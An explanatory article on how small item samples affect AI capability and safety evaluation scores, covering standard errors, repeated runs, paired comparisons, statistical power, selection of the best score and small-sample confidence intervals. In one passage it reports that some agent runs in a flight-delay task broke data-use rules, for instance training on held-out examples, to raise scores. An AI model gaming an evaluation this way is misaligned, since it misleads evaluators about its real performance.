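# How far the results of AI capability and safety evaluations depend on small samples of examples

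## What does a score on a few examples measure?

To evaluate an AI system, someone gives it a set of questions, prompts or tasks, called *items*, grades the responses, and reports the share that passed. Developers, governments and independent researchers use evaluations to learn what a model can do and whether it behaves dangerously. Developers also use the results to help decide whether to release the model.

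The number of items in an evaluation varies widely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, lists 5,000 for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 164 for HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. The top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of far harder mathematics problems, has only 43, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Hard items are expensive because expert mathematicians have to write and vet each problem, and a researcher in the right field may need days to solve one. Evaluations of long tasks or dangerous abilities face the same difficulty, and many of them use tens of items or fewer. Their scores might have been quite different if the evaluators had picked other items. How much that matters depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

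### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Suppose a model answers 24 of 30 items correctly. Its score of 80% is an exact record of what happened, but people usually treat it as an estimate of something they did not observe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, names two things the score could estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is the model's performance on exactly these 30 items. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider set of all potential items similar to them, which statisticians would call the *item population*.

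Sometimes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions is what matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving-theory test whose questions the authorities publish in advance and of famous open problems, where the goal is to solve that particular problem. Most evaluations, though, are meant to show how a model will handle other examples. With a safety test of 30 harmful requests, the concern is how the model will respond to requests that users send later, and hardly anyone cares about those 30 wordings for their own sake.

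A small sample adds far more error to an estimate of generalized accuracy than to one of benchmark accuracy. Benchmark accuracy covers only the 30 items, so if the model always gave the same answers, the 80% would have no error, however many items there were. The 30 items are a tiny part of the indefinitely large population that generalized accuracy covers. If a model can solve 80% of that population, a draw of 30 will contain 24 solvable items on average, but 21 or 27 would not be unusual. The gap between the score on the items drawn and the score on the whole population is the *sampling error*.

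Nobody can list the whole item population, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen, so the evaluator has to define it. Thirty Python exercises might represent Python exercises of that length and difficulty, or the work of a software engineer. There is no formula for choosing between these populations, but the calculations below apply only if the 30 items could plausibly be a random draw from the one chosen.

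### The standard error

A short calculation gives the typical size of the sampling error. Let p be the share of the item population that the model would get right. Draw one item at random and score it 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is p. With probability p the score lies 1 − p above that average, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

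p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent draws add up, so the number of correct answers in n items has variance np(1 − p). Turning that number into a share means dividing by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root brings the result back to the scale of the score:

standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

The *standard error* is the typical size of the error in the estimate, if someone were to repeat the sampling many times. Since p is unknown, evaluators put the observed score in its place. At 80% the formula gives these values:

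| Items | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 |
| 30 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Going from 30 items to 120 cuts it from 7.3 points to about 3.7, and reaching one point takes 1,600. Early items reduce the error most. Going from 10 to 30 removes more than five points, while going from 100 to 1,000 removes less than three.

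### Items and runs

A score depends on chance in the model's output as well as in the choice of items. A language model produces text by drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution, so it may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. This is called *run-to-run variation*. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Outputs often still vary at temperature zero, even though the model should then repeat itself exactly because it always takes the most probable piece. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to the servers, which process requests in batches. The batch size changes with the load, which changes the order of the additions inside the model and therefore how the sums are rounded.

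To see how the two sources combine, give every item its own probability that the model passes it in a single run. Call the variance of these probabilities across items B, for between items. Within one item of probability q, single runs have variance q(1 − q), by the same argument as before. Call the average of that over all items W, for within items. With n items and R runs of each, the variance of the mean score is

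(B + W/R) / n

Adding items shrinks the contributions of both B and W, because n divides the whole sum, while adding runs per item shrinks only the contribution of W. With a single run per item, B and W always add up to p(1 − p), so the standard errors in the table already include both.

Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference. The first always solves 24 of the 30 items and always fails the other six, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each item. A single run cannot distinguish them because their scores may be identical, and both have a standard error of 7.3 points for generalized accuracy. If each item is run ten times, the second model's standard error falls to 2.3 points. The first model's stays at 7.3 because it passes the same 24 items every time, so all its uncertainty comes from the items.

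Real models lie in between, and whether repetition is worthwhile depends on where they lie. Miller gives an example where the pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

In measured data, repeated runs help less than that. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so results on the same problem varied little between runs. For the median model, unlimited runs would have divided the variance of the score by only 1.34. At that ratio, unlimited runs of the 30-item test would reduce the standard error from 7.3 points to 6.3,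 about the same reduction as adding ten items and running the test once. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks with three runs of each, differences between tasks accounted for 85–92% of the variance.

These proportions depend on the sampling temperature and the difficulty of the items. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature, and their problems tended to be either easy or nearly impossible for a given model. More random output or more items of middling difficulty would make W larger. The proportions can also change when comparing two models on the same items. An item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation from the choice of items cancels in the difference between their scores. Wang found that run-to-run variation was typically the larger part in such comparisons.

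Miller advises against lowering the temperature to eliminate W, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature. In his example of a true/false test, pass probabilities that are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at the ordinary setting all become 0 or 1 at temperature zero. This eliminates W but raises B from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single run stays the same, and additional runs can no longer reduce it.

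### Confidence intervals

Evaluators who report uncertainty often give a *confidence interval*, a range around the score. Miller computes a 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a score of 24 out of 30, the interval is 80% plus or minus 14.3 percentage points, or roughly 66% to 94%.

The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. Suppose a thousand teams each draw their own 30 items from the same population, test the same model and compute an interval in the same way. Their scores will differ, so their intervals will too. If the method works as intended, about 950 of the intervals will contain the model's true generalized accuracy. The share that actually do is the method's *coverage*. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, a paper on how researchers misread such ranges, distinguishes the procedure, which has a coverage, from any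 single interval it produces, which is a fixed pair of numbers.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, lists as a fallacy the claim that the true value has a 95% chance of lying within a particular 95% confidence interval, such as 66% to 94%. The true value is either in that interval or outside it, and a statement about its probability also requires a *prior distribution*, an assumption about which values were plausible before the test. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, acknowledges that readers typically take an interval of 65% to 75% to mean 95% certainty. This misreading usually does little harm when there is plenty of data and no strong prior opinion. With ten items it can do more, and the formula for the interval also breaks down, giving a range from 55% to 105% for 8 correct out of 10.

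A confidence interval also applies to only one target, such as accuracy on the problems tested or accuracy on new problems. Zhou and colleagues show the effect of ignoring this and treating 99 problems with five runs each as 495 independent results. For the typical model, the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the 99 problems themselves. According to NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A margin of error is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator says which accuracy it refers to.

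### Bias

The errors discussed so far come from luck, and they average out as the number of items grows. *Bias* is an error that pushes the score in the same direction whichever items are drawn, so adding more items doesn't reduce it.

One cause is a set of items that does not resemble the population. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks. It gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A score on AIME questions would not predict how well a model handles large numbers, even if the test included thousands more questions of the same kind.

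Faulty grading is another cause, and a common one. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of them are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject correct solutions, which lowers scores, while others accept incomplete solutions, which raises them. The best models had reached 80.3%, so if the estimate is right, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. Epoch AI released a corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), human checkers judged about 30 of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be invalid, nearly all because of how a widely used test suite graded the answers.

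More items can make a biased result more misleading, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. Suppose a model would answer 80% of all such questions correctly, but the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten. Scores will then centre on 72%. With 30 items, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 88% and still includes the true 80%, but with 1,000 items it runs from 69% to 75% and no longer does.

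A larger sample can give a less accurate estimate if it is not random, which survey researchers call the Big Data Paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake in India with the official count. Both surveys overstated uptake, but the one with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, against 14% for the one with 2,700, because the larger sample was not random. A 95% interval does not account for such errors, since its coverage holds only if the sampling and measurement are sound.

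An evaluator can still look for such errors, but not by adding items. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the scoring method as a fixed choice whose effect stays the same no matter how many items and runs the evaluator adds. It proposes varying that choice, for instance by scoring the same answers in a second way, and reporting how much the result changes.

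## How much do scores and rankings change when other examples are drawn?

The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if someone drew other items. Researchers can check this estimate by drawing many small sets from a large pool and scoring the same model on each, but few have done so. Most experiments on unstable scores rerun the same items, which is simpler but doesn't show how much the score depends on which items were chosen.

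### Drawing other items

Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, measured how accuracy changes when different items are drawn from AfriXNLI, a test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For 16 African languages and two models of about 0.6 billion parameters each, they drew several random sets at each size from 50 to 500 items. Accuracy varied most from set to set when the sets had 50 to 100 items. The variation then fell steeply and levelled off at around 300 items, the minimum they recommend.

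The standard error formula predicts most of this. For a model that gets half the items right, it gives 7.1 percentage points at 50 items, 5.0 at 100, 2.9 at 300 and 2.2 at 500, so the error is still falling slowly after 300. Sets drawn from a fixed pool also become more alike as they grow. Two sets of 500 from a pool of 600 would share at least 400 items, so their scores would agree more closely than those on two entirely new sets.

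Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that small sets overestimate accuracy. In Yoruba, for example, accuracy was high with 50 items and declined steadily as the sets grew. But when items are drawn at random, a model's average accuracy over all possible sets of 50 equals its accuracy on the whole pool. A decline over a few sets is more likely to be due to chance, and in Kinyarwanda accuracy at first rose with the number of items. Both models showed the decline in Yoruba, but if they answered the same sets, one easy draw would have raised both scores.

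### Running the same items again

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and on 40 problems from another, the AMC. They changed only the seed between runs, the number that determines a computer's random choices. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a model that happens to solve two more gains almost seven.

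The paper gives the standard deviation between runs, meaning a run's typical distance from the average, as 5 to 15 points. But 15 points is too high for 30 problems that a model either passes or fails. Even if the model had a 50% chance of solving each problem, which is when scores vary most, the standard deviation would be only 9.1 points. The 15 probably refers to the gap between the best and worst runs. In the paper's results for more than 30 models with ten runs each, most standard deviations are between 2 and 8 points on AIME 2024 and below 2 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

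This much variation can make a new training method look effective when it isn't. The developers of Open-RS, a family of models built on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME 2024, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and the model they were built on scored 28.7%. None of the three differences was statistically significant. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

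Ten runs do not solve the problem of having only 30 items, though. For the original model, the standard error of a single run is 8.3 points, by the formula for a score of 28.7% on 30 items. Its runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Variances add, so the part that comes from the choice of problems is

sqrt(8.3² − 4.8²) ≈ 6.7 points.

That is larger than the part the reruns revealed, and no number of further runs would reduce it.

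The competition sets new problems every year, so each year's set can be treated as a new sample. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the same model averaged 22.3%, a drop of 6.4 points, and a larger version dropped from 52.3% to 39.0%. By the same calculation as before, the difference between two such sets has a standard error of 9 to 10 points, so luck in the choice of problems could explain either drop. Most of the other models also did worse in 2025, but that adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same two sets. Models trained with reinforcement learning lost more than others did, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as separate evidence that some models had overfitted to older problems. A difference in difficulty that affected all models equally would not explain these larger losses.

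Wang criticises several earlier measurements for leaving out the variation that comes from the choice of examples. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan et al., 2024), an early study of the subject, varied the training seed but kept the test questions fixed. Wang also considers the published confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, incorrect because they include only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

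### Repeated runs of agents

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A program called a scaffold or harness passes the model the results of each step. Small random differences early in a run can change which steps the agent takes later.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when an agent repeats the same tasks. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a reported issue in real software, and ran each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, one agent using Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the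 text and then pursued different solutions.

Results on individual tasks were much less stable than the totals. Another agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so five attempts would give mixed results on more than a third of the tasks.

Changes in individual task results partly cancel out in a large total but can dominate a small one. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web software, compared two runs of the same model at temperature zero that should have given identical results. Of 980 tasks, 113 changed from pass to fail or the reverse. The tasks came from 50 projects with about 20 tasks each. If changes in either direction are equally likely, changes at this rate would typically move the total score by about 1.1 points and a single project's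 score by 7.6 points. In one of the most extreme cases, a project's score fell from 30% to 0%.

*AgentLens* (2026) found a similar contrast between an overall score and its parts. It ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 combinations of a scenario and a simulated user. The agent passed the formal checks every time on 15 combinations, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. But the agent's overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, partly because the index also includes a judge's ratings, which varied less than the pass/fail checks.

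Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) devised a measure of this kind of inconsistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. An agent's consistency on a task is (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs in which it passes. This is 1 when all runs have the same result and 0 when half pass and half fail. The average over tasks ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

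The within-item variance W can be calculated from these figures, because (2q − 1)² equals 1 − 4q(1 − q). Subtracting the consistency from 1 and dividing by 4 gives the average of q(1 − q) over the tasks. With only five runs, that average underestimates W by a fifth, so it must be multiplied by 5/4. This gives a W of about 0.04 for the most consistent agent and about 0.14 for the least consistent. If those values held for the 26 customer-service tasks, the score from a single run would have a standard deviation of about 4 points for the first agent and 7 for the second, not counting variation from the choice of tasks.

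The published figures changed between versions of the study. The earlier version covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The formula in that version gave every task with mixed results a consistency of zero, even if four of the five runs agreed. The group corrected the mistake after readers pointed it out. Rabanser and colleagues still find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, so evaluators cannot count on better models to make single runs more repeatable.

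### When rankings change

Run-to-run variation changes a ranking only where the scores are close. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make software run faster, ran eight agents on the same tasks in three rounds. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The agents in first, second and last place stayed there in every round, and only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents swapped order between any two rounds. Three of the agents that swapped were within a quarter of a point of each other in the first round, while the leader was almost seven points ahead of the runner-up. Because every round used the same tasks, these results don't show how stable the ranking would be on new ones.

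With a single task, even many runs may not establish the ranking. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays and scored each resulting program by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran each of six pairings of an agent program with a model 52 times. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. A comparison based on three runs of each put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that detecting the observed differences would take 39 to 113 runs of each pairing.

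### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 75%. If they answered separate sets of items, B may simply have had an easier set. The two sampling errors are then independent, so their variances add. If both models answered the same items, much of that luck cancels out. For a single item, the variance of the difference is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

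where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two results rise and fall together. It is positive when the models tend to find the same items hard, and the more they do so, the more precise the comparison becomes.

When results are simply pass or fail, there is an easier way to calculate this. An item counts as +1 if only B passes it, −1 if only A does, and 0 if both pass or both fail. Let d be the share of items on which they disagree and D the true difference in accuracy. The average of the squared values is d and the average value is D, so

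Var(B − A) = d − D².

Suppose model A passes 70% of items and model B passes 75%. They disagree on 15% of items, with B alone passing 10% and A alone passing 5%. If both models answer the same items, the variance per item of the difference in their scores is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. If they answer separate sets, it is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3975. With 100 items per model, using the same items reduces the standard error of the difference from 6.3 percentage points to 3.8.

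This *paired comparison* needs no extra model runs, but it requires each model's result on each item, because one cannot tell from two total scores how often the models disagreed. Miller therefore recommends that developers publish the score difference between each pair of models, with its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, for cases where the item results are missing. On most evaluations, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For models scoring 70% and 75%, this corresponds to disagreement on about 20% of items, somewhat more than in the example. Two supposedly identical runs in *WatchPoint* disagreed on 11.5% of tasks, so some of this disagreement is not due to differences between the models.

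Averaging several runs of each item evens out the random variation between runs. Wang shows the effect on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval for two models near 50% accuracy. If each model runs once and only the overall scores are compared, they must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Either comparing the models problem by problem or averaging many runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

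Repetition helps most when the models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging over five successive stages of training. Repetition helps less when more of the variation comes from the choice of items. On CRUXEval, another programming test, differences between runs contributed more variation than the choice of items at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2.

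### How many items does a comparison need?

An evaluator can work out before starting whether a test has enough examples to detect a difference of a given size between two models. Researchers usually call a difference *statistically significant* if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When two models are equally good, this rule produces a false alarm 5% of the time. *Statistical power* is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%.

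Observed differences scatter around the true one. To exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie 0.84 standard errors above it, which puts it 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. If v is the variance of the difference per item, the standard error is sqrt(v/n), and solving for the number of items gives

n = 2.80² × v / D² ≈ 7.85 × v / D².

If one model scores 70% and the other 75%, D is 0.05 and D² is 0.0025. With separate item sets, v is 0.3975 and each model needs about 1,250 items. If both models answer the same items and disagree on 15% of them, v falls to 0.1475 and about 460 items are enough. If they disagree on 20%, which is closer to Wang's rule of thumb, they need about 620.

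Most evaluations have a fixed number of items, so it is often more useful to calculate the smallest improvement they can detect. The next table gives this improvement over a model that scores 70%, assuming 80% power and one run per item.

| Items per model | Separate item sets | Same items, 15% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 points | Not possible |
| 100 | 16 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 7.8 points | 4.8 points |

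The second column has no number for 30 items because the difference in accuracy can't exceed the share of items on which the models disagree. At best, B passes every item that A passes and another 15% of the items. On 30 items, that would average four or five disagreements, all in B's favour. An exact test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance, and six or more would occur only about 29% of the time. For a 30-item test to have 80% power, B would have to be about 25 points better than A, even if A never passed an item that B failed.

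Since a 30-item test will miss most differences of practical interest, failing to find one is weak evidence that two models are equally good. The 500-item row also supports a warning from Bjarnason and colleagues that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified may be noise. For smaller differences the number of items rises with the inverse square, so detecting one point takes about 25 times as many items as detecting five. (These calculations are for ordinary accuracies. Detecting a change in a rare harm requires a different one.)

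The number of repeated runs needed follows the same inverse-square rule. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Those runs can only show which agent is better at those 500 tasks.

### Choosing the highest score

Evaluators often test many models, or many versions of one model, and report the highest score. The model with the highest score is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too.

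If ten models can each answer 70% of the item population and each gets its own random set of 30 items, any one model's score will average 70% over repeated draws, but the highest of the ten scores will average about 82%. If the top-scoring model then answered 30 new items, its score would average 70%. A larger test reduces the exaggeration, from 12 points with 30 items to about 7 with 100 and 3 with 500.

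Giving all ten models the same items also helps, because luck that raises every score does not affect which model wins. If each pair of models disagrees on 15% of items, the winner's score on a 30-item test is still 7 or 8 points too high on average.

Small tests also often rank the wrong model first. Suppose nine models have a true accuracy of 70% and a tenth has 75%. If each model answers its own set of 30 items and ties are broken at random, the tenth comes first only about 22% of the time, compared with 10% if the model were chosen at random. With 500 items each, it comes first about 80% of the time.

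The same exaggeration occurs when someone runs one system repeatedly and reports only the best result. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the Qwen3-32B agent at temperature zero averaged 22.3% over ten runs and scored 25.2% in its best run. A developer who reported only that run could claim an improvement of almost three points without having changed the agent.

The highest-scoring result also needs closer inspection than a typical one, because it is more likely to be faulty. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules on using data, for instance by training on examples reserved for checking the program. Excluding those 10 runs lowered the best AUC from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the spread between the pairings' averages.

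Evaluators can avoid exaggerating the winner's score by choosing the winner on one set of items and scoring it on another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this with repeated attempts at the flight-delay task. They chose the best rule-abiding result of three using 100,000 flights that the agents could see, then scored it on a million unseen flights. The median AUC on the unseen flights was 0.0081 higher than for a single attempt, so choosing the best of three did improve the result. But the unseen flights came from the same year as those used for choosing. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the original code.

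Rerunning the winner on the same items does not replace testing it on new ones. If each of the ten models solves the same items on every run, the winner will score 82% every time, because its luck came from which items were drawn. An evaluator with only 30 items could choose the winner on 15 and report its score on the other 15. This removes the exaggeration but raises the standard error of the reported score from 8.4 points to 11.8.

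## How should the margin of error be calculated when examples are few?

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the *central limit theorem*. Under this theorem, if someone repeatedly takes the average of many independent draws, the averages follow a bell-shaped curve, the normal distribution, almost regardless of how the single draws are distributed. The interval uses 1.96 because about 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

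The theorem describes what happens as the number of draws grows, but it doesn't specify how many draws are enough. The interval also relies on a second approximation, because its standard error is calculated from the observed score instead of the unknown true accuracy. Both approximations work well with thousands of items but can fail badly with tens, especially when the score is close to 0% or 100%.

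### Where the usual interval fails

Suppose a model solves 42 of the 43 problems in the top tier of FrontierMath. Its score is 97.7%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, and the usual interval runs from 93.2% to 102.2%. If the model solves all 43, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. The standard error is also zero if the model solves none.

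These cases are common in small evaluations. With 14 or more items, the interval extends past 100% whenever the model fails one, two or three of them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found both faults when they computed the usual intervals for real results from two tests. One had 20 questions that required an agent to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one per letter. The other had 15 problems from the 2025 AIME.

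Cutting the interval off at 100% doesn't fix it, because the lower end is also wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would solve at least 42 of 43 problems about 6% of the time, and a 95% interval normally excludes only values that would give such a high score less than 2.5% of the time. The usual interval excludes 90% because it uses a standard error of 2.3 points, but the standard error would be 4.6 points if the true accuracy were 90%.

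### The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. His interval contains every true accuracy p for which the observed score s lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated at p itself. Writing z for 1.96, the condition is

|s − p| ≤ z × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation for the two ends of the interval:

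(n + z²)p² − (2ns + z²)p + ns² = 0

Its solutions are

p = [s + z²/(2n) ± z × sqrt(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 42 passes out of 43, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 87.9% to 99.6%. Its centre is 93.8%, the score the model would have with about 1.9 extra passes and 1.9 extra failures. This shift towards 50% keeps the interval between 0% and 100%, and the shift gets smaller as the number of items grows. The interval has some width even when the model passes every item.

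Wilson's method still uses the normal distribution as an approximation. Clopper and Pearson's method of 1934 avoids it by using the exact probability of each possible number of passes. The lower end is the accuracy at which a result of 42 or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%:

p⁴³ + 43p⁴²(1 − p) = 0.025, so p = 0.877.

The upper end is the accuracy at which 42 or fewer passes would have a probability of 2.5%:

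1 − p⁴³ = 0.025, so p = 0.999.

This interval contains the true accuracy in at least 95% of samples, whatever the accuracy and the number of items. The figure is usually above 95%, because the number of passes must be a whole number, so the probabilities are rarely exactly 2.5%. The interval is therefore wider than it needs to be.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, under which every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the test. If the true accuracy is p, the probability of a particular sequence of 42 passes and one failure is p⁴²(1 − p). Multiplying the prior by this probability and rescaling gives the *posterior distribution*, which describes how plausible each accuracy is after the test. With k passes in n items, the posterior is a standard curve called

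Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k),

which here is Beta(43, 2). Cutting 2.5% off each end leaves a *credible interval* from 88.0% to 99.4%. Anyone who accepts the prior may say that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of lying in this range.

| Result | Usual | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55.2–104.8% | 49.0–94.3% | 44.4–97.5% | 48.2–94.0% |
| 24 of 30 | 65.7–94.3% | 62.7–90.5% | 61.4–92.3% | 62.5–90.4% |
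| 42 of 43 | 93.2–102.2% | 87.9–99.6% | 87.7–99.9% | 88.0–99.4% |

The three alternatives are much closer to each other than to the usual interval. All of them assume that each item is scored pass or fail, that the items are independent random draws from the population, and that the evaluator chose the number of items in advance. An evaluator who checks the score as results come in and stops when it looks good needs a different kind of interval.

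### How often do the intervals contain the true accuracy?

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their intended coverage at every size, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide.

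Much of the shortfall comes from scores of exactly 0% or 100%. When true accuracies are spread evenly, every number of passes is equally likely, so 2 out of every n + 1 data sets of n items have one of these scores. For those data sets, the usual interval has no width and always misses the true accuracy. This alone limits its average coverage to 50% with 3 items and 82% with 10. With 100 items, only 2% of data sets have these scores, but they still account for about three quarters of the gap between the intended 95% coverage and the actual average of 92.5%.

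An average over all accuracies therefore hides how much depends on the model being tested. For a given true accuracy, the exact probabilities of each score give the following coverage for the usual 95% interval:

| True accuracy | 10 items | 30 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| 80% | 89% | 95% | 93% |
| 95% | 40% | 78% | 88% |

With 30 items, the usual interval works well for a model that would pass half or four fifths of the population of items. For a model that would pass 95%, the interval misses the true accuracy more than a fifth of the time, mainly because the model has a 21% chance of a perfect score, which gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval covers a true accuracy of 95% in 91%, 94% and 97% of samples at the three sample sizes. The choice of interval matters most in safety evaluations, which often produce scores near 0% or 100% because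 developers want harmful responses to be rare.

Two common remedies for small samples do not solve the problem. One replaces 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t-distribution, such as 2.05 for 30 items, but the calculated standard error for a perfect score is zero, so the margin of error is still zero. When Bowyer and colleagues tried t-based intervals for the difference between two models, the intervals for very small samples were more than 100 percentage points wide. The other remedy, the *bootstrap*, draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their averages. If the model passed every item, every new sample is also perfect, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals also missed the true value too often, even with 10,000 resamples.

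Their main simulation favours the Beta method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. They therefore also drew accuracies from other distributions, including one concentrated around 83%, while keeping the uniform prior. The Beta intervals were then too wide in small samples, but the excess shrank quickly with more data. The coverage of the Beta intervals was generally no worse than that of the usual interval.

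### When is the usual interval good enough?

Miller recommends using the central limit theorem to calculate the margin of error for any evaluation with a large number of questions, and considers the bootstrap usually unnecessary. In one example, he calculates that an evaluation needs 969 questions for adequate statistical power, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues agree with him that intervals based on the theorem work for benchmarks with thousands of items, and that evaluators should report error bars, compare models item by item and allow for related questions. They object to using these intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, but decline to name an exact cut-off because the number needed depends on circumstances that the evaluator cannot know beforehand.

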